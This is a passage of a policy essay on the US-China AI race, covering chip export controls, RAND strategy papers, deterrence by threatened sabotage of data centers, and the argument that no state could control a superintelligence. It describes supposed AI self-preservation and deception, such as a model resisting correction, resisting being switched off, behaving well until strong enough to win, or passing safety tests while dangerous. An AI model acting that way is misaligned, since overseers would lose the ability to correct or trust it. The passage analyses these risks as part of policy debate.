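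President Trump put the case more simply in July 2026, telling CNBC, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He said in the same interview that AI needed some guard rails but that "you want to do as little as possible". By the end of the month he had moved slightly. IANS's *AI bigger than internet, US must maintain lead over China, says Trump* (2026) reports that he called for the US to keep its lead while the government carefully weighs the need for regulation.

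None of these official versions depends on superintelligence. A country can profit from having the best AI industry even if the technology improves slowly, so this case for a lead would hold even if Aschenbrenner's dates were wrong. But it would then justify much less. Aschenbrenner himself says that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. Coming second in AI is a catastrophe only if the country that comes first gains an advantage that no other country can overcome.

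### How a country keeps a lead

According to Aschenbrenner, China's way to compete is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". A country that wants to stay ahead therefore has to build quickly, protect its labs' secrets and keep the best chips away from its rivals.

How quickly a country can build AI now depends largely on electricity. Aschenbrenner estimated that the largest training cluster he foresaw, costing a trillion dollars, would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. He expected power to limit the biggest clusters more than chips would. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown. Trump also calls rapid growth in energy supply essential to the US lead, according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). He told CNBC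 that the AI industry would need twice the electricity the country now has, and that he was letting companies build their own power plants next to their data centers.

The second task is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Aschenbrenner thought the American labs' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that lab security was so poor that China could steal them. He wrote that the key ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call. Stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher would be worse still, because the thief could put the system to work immediately, and one theft could end a lead that had taken years to build.

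A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were doing this with American models, according to *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race* (2026). Better security doesn't prevent distillation, since the answers are what the company sells. The Action Plan also makes American models easier for rivals to get. It encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that the rest of the world builds on American technology.

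Washington's efforts to keep its lead have focused mostly on chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in the most important technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chips are a good target because training a large model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

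Aschenbrenner praised these controls but doubted they would hold China back for long. China could already make chips using the same generation of technology as Nvidia's A100, which had been a leading AI chip a few years earlier. He estimated that Huawei's equivalent gave a third to a half of the performance for the same money. Manufacturing is a small part of a data center's cost, so he thought a determined government could pay the difference. He was less sure how many such chips China could produce.

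American policy has wavered since then. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales, including his adviser David Sacks, argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents answer that chips sold to China will train Chinese models. Sacks wants a larger lead in world market share, while his opponents want a larger lead for the best American model over the best Chinese one.

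### The rule on rented chips

Until late 2026 the controls left a large gap. They restricted shipping chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet from a data center in another country.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule gives Washington leverage over the data center's owner, who wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips, even where it has none over the companies renting the computing power.

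Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, is one of the tenants with the most to lose. If it lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

How much the rule would add to an American lead depends on what Moonshot could do with the extra time. Suppose it now releases a major model every six months. If each release still brought it as close to its rivals as before, because it could learn from published research and their products, the rule would put it at most six months further behind, and only just before each release. But if each release improved on the last only by as much as before, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed and fall a further six months behind every year.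 After four years it would have lost two years, the lead that Aschenbrenner calls healthy.

Moonshot's estimate also counts against Aschenbrenner's view that China could manage with its own chips. If Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough, losing rented Nvidia chips would hurt less. But the sources are anonymous, and a company in Moonshot's position may gain from exaggerating the harm, for instance when asking Beijing for help. The estimate assumes a total loss of access, but the rule requires licenses, which the government can grant, and companies renting chips can hide behind foreign subsidiaries. The estimate also doesn't show what China will be able to make in five years, after the controls have sent Huawei many new customers.

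### Planning for more than one future

Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead for the United States in 2022, but by 2026 he was asking what the country should do if it can't tell which kind of AI is coming. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the website Kritik Bakis republished, he and Tal Feldman start from three disagreements, over whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower and more uneven gains, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier.

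Three questions with two possible answers each give eight possible worlds, and Aschenbrenner's plan fits one of them well, the world where superintelligence is coming, it is hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, a head start soon disappears, and the United States would do better to spend its money on defenses against the AI that everyone will have. If progress is slow, a country gains more from using AI in its factories and armed forces than from owning the best model. If China isn't racing, an American rush to build superintelligence may persuade it to start.

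RAND, the research institute that helped develop American nuclear strategy, reached a similar position in September 2026 with *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes it in *Import AI 473* (2026). RAND identifies five unanswered questions: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people can live stably alongside advanced AI, whether rivals can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress another country's AI program. The paper describes seven strategies, each of which looks sensible or reckless depending on the answers.

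| Strategy | What the United States would do | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | A decisive lead is possible and America can hold it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Rivals can cooperate, and people can coexist with advanced AI |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside testing and the ability to recover from accidents | People can coexist with advanced AI |
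| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | Danger is close and rivals can agree to hold back |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programs | Suppressing other programs is possible |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements that could survive hostile AI | Every other strategy has failed |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition produce safety along the way | Danger is distant, or delay is more dangerous than AI |

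Aschenbrenner's plan is closest to the first row. RAND's own recommendation, which it calls "Freedom of Action", is to pay now for abilities that would be useful under several of these strategies. It has four parts:

- **People and AI.** The government would invest in AI safety, tools that preserve human agency, wider sharing of the benefits and preparation for economic disruption.
- **Security between states.** It would learn what the most advanced systems at home and abroad can do and where the computing power is, and develop the technology to verify possible agreements.
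- **The security services.** It would overhaul the existing defense and intelligence institutions so that they can both use AI and cope with it.
- **The capacity to respond.** Citizens, companies and officials would get better information about AI, and the government would draw up emergency plans for a crisis.

Developing verification technology now would keep options open for the United States. If it later wants a moratorium or a joint project with China, it will need a way to check compliance, and that may take years to develop. If it never wants an agreement, it will have wasted some money. Amodei makes a similar argument for chip export controls. They give the United States more time, whether it means to win or to negotiate. But they can also close off an option, because China has less reason to join a common project if the United States has cut it off from chips.

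Other RAND researchers had been working in the same direction. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six strategies and looks for "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation for any of them. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for much the same human and security foundations that make up the first two parts of Freedom of Action. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) moves furthest from the idea of a race. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They would instead make the AI industry more resilient, since a country that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason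 to panic about coming second. Their proposal draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

*Freedom of Action* is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about means, but it still aims to secure an American advantage, alongside what RAND calls "humanity's survival with agency". Trying to keep every option open is also risky because some options expire. A government that waits to learn whether a decisive lead is possible may find out only when a rival has one. Chinese planners can't see American intentions, so if the United States builds the capacity for both dominance and cooperation, they will probably prepare for dominance.

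### Whether a leader would slow down

Many safety researchers object that a lead is worthless unless the leader uses it for safety. Aschenbrenner agrees and treats this as a reason to want a lead. He expects that developers may have to stop for perhaps six months while AI is rapidly improving itself, or move much of their computing power from building better models to making them safe. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so in his view it would probably not pause.

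A country acting alone needs a lead to slow down without falling behind, but two evenly matched rivals could also slow down if each could check that the other had done so. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a secret program to build more would not have changed much. With superintelligence, a few months of cheating might be decisive. But if so, his own plan to use a lead to slow down is also in trouble, because the leader has nearly as much reason as a cheating rival to keep going, especially when it can't be sure how far behind a secretive rival is.

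It is also unclear who would slow down. The American lead is spread across several competing companies, and a lab that stopped for six months would lose its place to another American lab long before China caught up. Aschenbrenner would solve this by having the government take over the leading labs. Dubach says this proposal depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale quickly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues that developers must slow down and that commercial incentives make the risks worse.

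So far the US government has shown little sign of wanting to use its lead this way. Clark thinks its strategy is closest to RAND's "acceleration", and compares it to putting all the money into a car's engine and none into seatbelts, headlights or brakes. He works for a company that has campaigned for regulation, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Trump's remark about doing as little as possible fits Clark's description.

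RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* applies a distinction drawn by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. An American president has a special duty to protect Americans, which a Chinese leader does not share, but everyone has a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere. Nagel thought that both kinds of reason were legitimate and that no argument could remove the tension between them. The paper holds that the risk of catastrophe should limit which national strategies a leader may choose. A president could then seek a lead, but would have to stop racing once the race seriously endangered everyone. To keep to that limit, a government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop, such as a model that resisted correction in tests, and neither Trump nor the Action Plan has named any such evidence.

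## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for superintelligence, whereas plans for a national lead assume that rivals will let the leading state succeed. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to turn it into a stable form of deterrence.

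### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American lab is a few months from superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, they may soon have weapons that China can't match, perhaps including some that could disable its nuclear forces. If they lose control of it, it may threaten China as much as it threatens the United States. So China has reason to fear the project whether or not American engineers can control what they are building.

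How much a state should fear a rival's success depends on the size of the rival's lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, noted that China was only about six months behind and could very likely steal the best American models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer, much as Aschenbrenner does, that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI does all of the research, a stage they call an "intelligence recursion".

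Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, looked for an American promise of restraint that would still bind after the United States had won the race to superintelligence. His best candidate was to write into the model's rules that it must not help the United States overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard. He doubted that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the safeguard was real.

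### From spying to strikes

A worried state would begin with espionage to find out how far its rival had got. It could then covertly disrupt the training of a model, and after that launch open cyberattacks on data centers. Physical strikes on data centers would come next, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a smaller measure is enough.

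Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A lab could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into its models.

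Without rules, states would attack one another's computers on thin evidence. Under the strategy, they would say in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, and they would keep discussing these red lines as the technology changes. They would accept inspections of their data centers and build them far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival could take for preparation to race to superintelligence. This would leave valuable property open to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union left whole cities open to attack when they limited missile defenses in 1972.

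### The other two parts of the strategy

Deterrence is meant for states, which have much to lose. It would not work on a terrorist group that wanted help making a virus, so the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Labs would guard their model weights and build in safeguards so that the models refuse dangerous requests.

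Nonproliferation and deterrence place conflicting demands on lab security. MAIM depends on rival states being able to see into each other's labs and disrupt them, while nonproliferation depends on keeping thieves out. Delaney notices this conflict, and his list of policies for people who favor MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. The labs would have to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang but not the Chinese intelligence services, and a lab that aimed for this could easily end up with too little security or too much.

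The third part is competitiveness. The United States would make more of its own AI chips, since a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, and would adopt AI in its armed forces, particularly in drones. This overlaps with the case for a national lead, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly want to keep the country from falling behind. Two states with similar AI capabilities have less reason to sabotage each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) emphasizes the danger that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, and the chip policy would reduce that danger too.

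### When the threat is credible

A simple rule helps to sort the objections. A rival will sabotage a project if

p × q × L > C

where *p* is the chance that sabotage works, *q* is the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, *L* is the rival's loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of acting, including the risk of escalation.

Suppose that the project has an even chance of success (q = 0.5), and that the rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded and 20 by attempting sabotage. If sabotage has a 60% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 30, which is more than 20, so the threat is credible. If it has a 30% chance, it prevents an expected loss of only 15, and the rival would do better not to attempt it. The threat is credible when sabotage has more than a 40% chance of working.

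No government will ever know these numbers, and the rule assumes that states calculate calmly. But it shows what an objection must establish. Hardened data centers reduce *p*, secrecy makes *q* hard to estimate, and the danger of war raises *C*. Anyone who doubts that a lead would be decisive is arguing that *L* is small.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

A state under MAIM acts before its rival has an advantage, whereas under mutual assured destruction (MAD) it retaliates after an attack.

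| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before a rival gains a decisive advantage |
| What prompts it | Missiles on their way | A judgment that an AI project has become too dangerous |
| What each side can observe | Launches, which satellites and radar pick up within minutes | Buildings, chips and power use, but much less of what a model can do |
| Whether the attacker is known | Nearly always | Often not, if the sabotage is covert |
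| What has to survive | Enough weapons to hit back | A way to reach the rival's project |
| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | Nobody knows |
| What happens if no one acts | The weapons stay where they are | The AI keeps improving and might escape control |

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made MAD work. They judged that MAIM clearly lacked four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, known attackers and a shared understanding of the rules. They thought it doubtful that MAIM had the other three.

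Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM works by preemption, so it doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike. Nor do states need to identify attackers, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, no matter who would do it. They are right on both points, and anonymity may help the saboteur by making it less risky to act. But preemption depends more on good information than retaliation does. A state about to preempt has to predict what its rival's computers will be able to do in six months, whereas a state that has just lost a city knows it is under attack.

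In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr makes a deeper objection, that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what that logic was. Let *V* be the value of winning a nuclear war, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of acting and *π* the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons. A first strike pays only if *V* is greater than

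(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If a first strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, victory has to be worth about 122 to justify it. If the chance is only 10%, victory has to be worth 9,100. Hidden submarines kept the chance very low, so each side could wait rather than strike first.

In a race to AGI, a state that waits has no such protection in the same model. If the leader succeeds, the follower can't retaliate, and if the leader loses control, the follower suffers the disaster too. Under MAIM, the follower can instead threaten to sabotage the leader's project before either happens.

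MAIM has one advantage over a nuclear first strike. A country that loses its data centers still has its nuclear weapons, so a government that fears sabotage has less reason to panic than one that fears a disarming attack. But the victim can still retaliate, and the saboteur has to count that as part of *C*.

### What a rival can see

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold explains that a government without a clear view of its rival's project can miss signs of a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly.

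Suppose again that sabotage has a 60% chance of working. If a project has a 50% chance of success but foreign analysts estimate 10%, they will value sabotage at 6, less than its cost of 20, and do nothing. If a harmless project has a 5% chance and they estimate 50%, they will value sabotage at 30 and attack, although its correct value is 3.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made a similar criticism in 2025. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least adds inspections and regular talks. That is a good answer if the alternative is a race without rules, but it is less persuasive against a proposal like Mazarr's, in which both states would promise not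 to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Spying can partly solve this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already have reason to watch a rival's AI labs, and the agencies may learn enough to start bargaining over inspections.

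But even a spy who could read every file in a lab would share the lab's uncertainty about what its models will be able to do. Developers can't say in advance how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and a model often becomes more capable after its main training, when people refine it and give it new tools.

### Red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at the intelligence recursion, where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI only assists, but there may be no clear point at which one becomes the other. MIRI expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, and Rendall and colleagues think early stages of such a process are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. A lab could automate one task after another without any one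 step appearing to cross the line.

Strategists call this salami slicing. It works because the rival tends to weigh the losses from acting against the danger added by the latest step alone. If a new step raises the project's chance of success by two percentage points, sabotage would prevent an additional expected loss of only 1.2 (0.6 × 0.02 × 100), which is too little to justify a confrontation in which the rival would lose 20. The rival should consider the total chance of success, since sabotage becomes worthwhile when that passes one in three, but no visible event marks that point.

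Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold for a response. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead those countries to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

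These cases show that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. But in both, the forbidden act would be an unmistakable event, a blackout or an aircraft over Poland, while gradual automation inside a company can go on for years without any such event. The escalation ladder helps because a small act of sabotage would warn the other side that it had gone too far, but only if the victim realized it had been sabotaged and could guess why. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage easier but less effective as a warning.

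### Progress too fast to answer

According to MIRI, a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before anyone abroad had noticed it and decided what to do. If detection and a decision take two months and the recursion takes one, *p* is zero, however good the saboteurs are. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney thinks this middle range is where MAIM fits, because a faster recursion would take China by surprise and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

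MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centers. Both are far easier to observe than a model's abilities. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and expect inspections to make them enforceable.

But an earlier line is harder to justify fighting over. Suppose an attack on an unfinished data center has a 90% chance of working, but the project would have had only a 20% chance of producing superintelligence. Sabotage would then prevent an expected loss of 18, which is still less than 20. MIRI's version would also forbid work that both countries now regard as normal business, and it would delay many of AI's benefits. It would therefore need an agreement, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating.

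### Whether sabotage would work

Most of the technical criticism concerns *p*. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. The computer worm Stuxnet is the best-known example of software that destroys machinery, and according to MIRI it probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed down, but he has yet to see one stop.

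Physical attacks might do more damage, but the RAND authors argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild, spread its training over many sites or move underground. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear program and hid it.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a fairly good answer for the near term. The largest training runs still need a great many chips, and a state that dispersed or buried them would fall behind while doing so. Delaney suggests that a rival might not have to stop a project, because if the United States suspected tampering with its models, it might not trust them for military use.

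A delay can also be enough. A country that is six months behind needs to delay the leader by only six months to draw level, and it can repeat the operation. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends the paper and counts even the theft of a model as a kind of maiming, because theft narrows the gap although it destroys nothing.

The answer gets weaker with time. A government that expects to face sabotage for years has reason to prepare for it, and once its preparations push sabotage's chance of success below 40%, the threat in the example fails. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. If states harden their defenses faster than they can negotiate that move, MAIM could end before anything has replaced it.

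### Whether anyone would risk war

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Even a small risk of nuclear war matters. Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 500 for the rival, five times the loss from American domination. Each additional percentage point of risk then adds 5 to the expected loss from sabotage. If sabotage would otherwise prevent an expected loss of 30 and cause one of 20, a little over two additional points are enough to make the threat no longer credible.

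Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could attack it without risking its own cities. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, especially while superintelligence remains theoretical.

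Rendall and colleagues also give the best counterexample. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a real danger of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba, even though the missiles would have given the Soviet Union much less than a decisive advantage. President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think states might take the same risk over AI, particularly if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Kennedy began with a naval blockade and kept air strikes in reserve, which is how the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* is supposed to work. But he had photographs of the missiles, and states may not have such clear evidence of a rival's progress in AI.

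Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defense, since the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the norms, but in a crisis the response depends on how the victim sees the attack. If an American president thinks that American companies were operating lawfully, he will treat the destruction of their data centers as an act of war, even if Beijing calls it self-defense.

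States other than China might also turn to sabotage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. Unlike China, Russia can't hope to catch up, and if it also lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development, it might prefer war.

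### Whether the threat would stop the race

Even a credible threat may fail to deter. The RAND paper points out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat adds very little reason to stop.

The threat of sabotage may not deter the leader even when sabotage would probably work. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, that its project has a 50% chance of success if it isn't sabotaged, and that sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping it. Racing on still brings an expected gain of 20 (0.4 × 0.5 × 100), while stopping brings nothing, so the leader will continue unless the expected losses from racing are greater than 20. With sabotage 60% likely to work, the rival would therefore be right to attack and the leader would be right to race, which makes conflict likely.

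MIRI uses the standard distinction between *deterrence by denial*, which convinces a state that its effort will fail, and *deterrence by punishment*, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage is a form of denial, and denial works only if failure is nearly certain. Where sabotage can't make failure that certain, the deterring state would also have to threaten punishment by attacking things unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

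Hendrycks and Khoja's largest concession is that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but a strategy that only slows and exposes a bid for dominance offers much less than one that prevents it.

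Their better argument is that deterrence leads toward agreement. The calculation above assumes that a state gets nothing if it stops. But if its rival stops too, it is safe from domination and from a machine that neither side controls, and that safety may be worth more than a gamble with an expected gain of 20. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange. The threat of sabotage would then serve mainly to get both sides to negotiate, and an agreement's success would depend on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

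### How likely MAIM is, and the alternative

Delaney gave rough probabilities for each step of the argument. He estimated a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

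Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but his second step already includes a six-month delay. The chance of that delay is therefore 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way. He notes that the steps also depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but judging by them, a sympathetic reader can take MAIM seriously as a possibility and still doubt that the world will work that way.

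*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the argument to general readers, is more cautious and says that MAIM will become "the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. This may be partly because successful covert sabotage would look like an accident. Mazarr's simpler explanation is that neither the American nor the Chinese government thinks it is about to lose. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

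Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents. AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller's strategy at RAND, has a similar aim. It would add defenses against an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

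In the model, MAIM is meant to keep *p* high, so that every project stays vulnerable, while resilience is meant to make *L* small, so that nobody needs to attack. If a country's defenses cut its loss from a rival's superintelligence to 30, down from 100, sabotage with a 60% chance of success would prevent an expected loss of only 9. The country would leave the project alone without any promise or threat.

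This works only if defenses can keep up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give a country time to adapt. If he is right, MAIM adds a risk of war to guard against a sudden leap that won't happen. But if a recursion does produce a sudden leap, his advice to hide and harden data centers will have removed the best chance of stopping it. The United States would also find it hard to prepare for both possibilities, because Beijing couldn't tell whether a data center had been buried to survive an attack or to finish the race in secret.

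## The objection that no state could control what it built

Advocates of a national lead and defenders of mutual sabotage both worry mainly about what a rival government would do with superintelligence. A third group thinks the rival hardly matters, because if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders want, the country that wins the race ends up no better off than the country that loses it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy it led, but that if its machine escaped control, the machine would be at the top instead.

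### Why a superintelligence might not obey

The bluntest version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their claim covers any superintelligence made with methods like today's, whether the builder is American or Chinese, careless or well-meaning.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Rather than writing a model's behavior line by line, engineers set up a network of many billions of numbers and let a computer adjust them until the model's outputs score well. Many different aims could earn the same score, and engineers can't read the numbers well enough to tell which aims the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having surviving children. People now know this and use contraception anyway. In the same way, a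 superintelligence could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue other aims.

A machine could achieve almost any aim more easily if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. So a machine with the wrong aim would have a reason to resist people, and to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

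Critics complain that the book argues by parable and offers no testable theory. The comparison with evolution is also loose. Developers can, to some extent, inspect a model, tell it what they want and correct mistakes the next day, none of which was possible when evolution shaped brains. The weakest step is probably from aims that differ somewhat from the intended ones to aims that would kill everyone. Every step must hold for extinction to be nearly certain. But the case against racing doesn't require near-certainty, because a one in ten chance of catastrophe could be enough to change what a sensible government would do.

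Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is less certain about the outcome but names a more specific cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, attributes the danger to agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and could check other AI systems' actions before they happened. If it worked, a country could have much of the scientific benefit of advanced AI without building a system that might resist its control. But a government that feared its rival might still prefer to build an agent.

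Tegmark applied the objection to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. He argued that the AI race is a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He wanted each government, out of self-interest, to set safety standards that would stop its own companies from building AI they couldn't control. In a later post, Tegmark described a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that because superintelligence is inevitable, their own company or country should build it first.

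Whether the race is suicidal depends on whether the winner could control what it built. Someone who believes that a lab could build a powerful system in a sealed facility and test it there before release can accept most of what Tegmark says about the danger and still want to build it first. The tests might produce evidence that helps persuade other governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system smart enough to need containing may be able to pass the tests even if it is dangerous.

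### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

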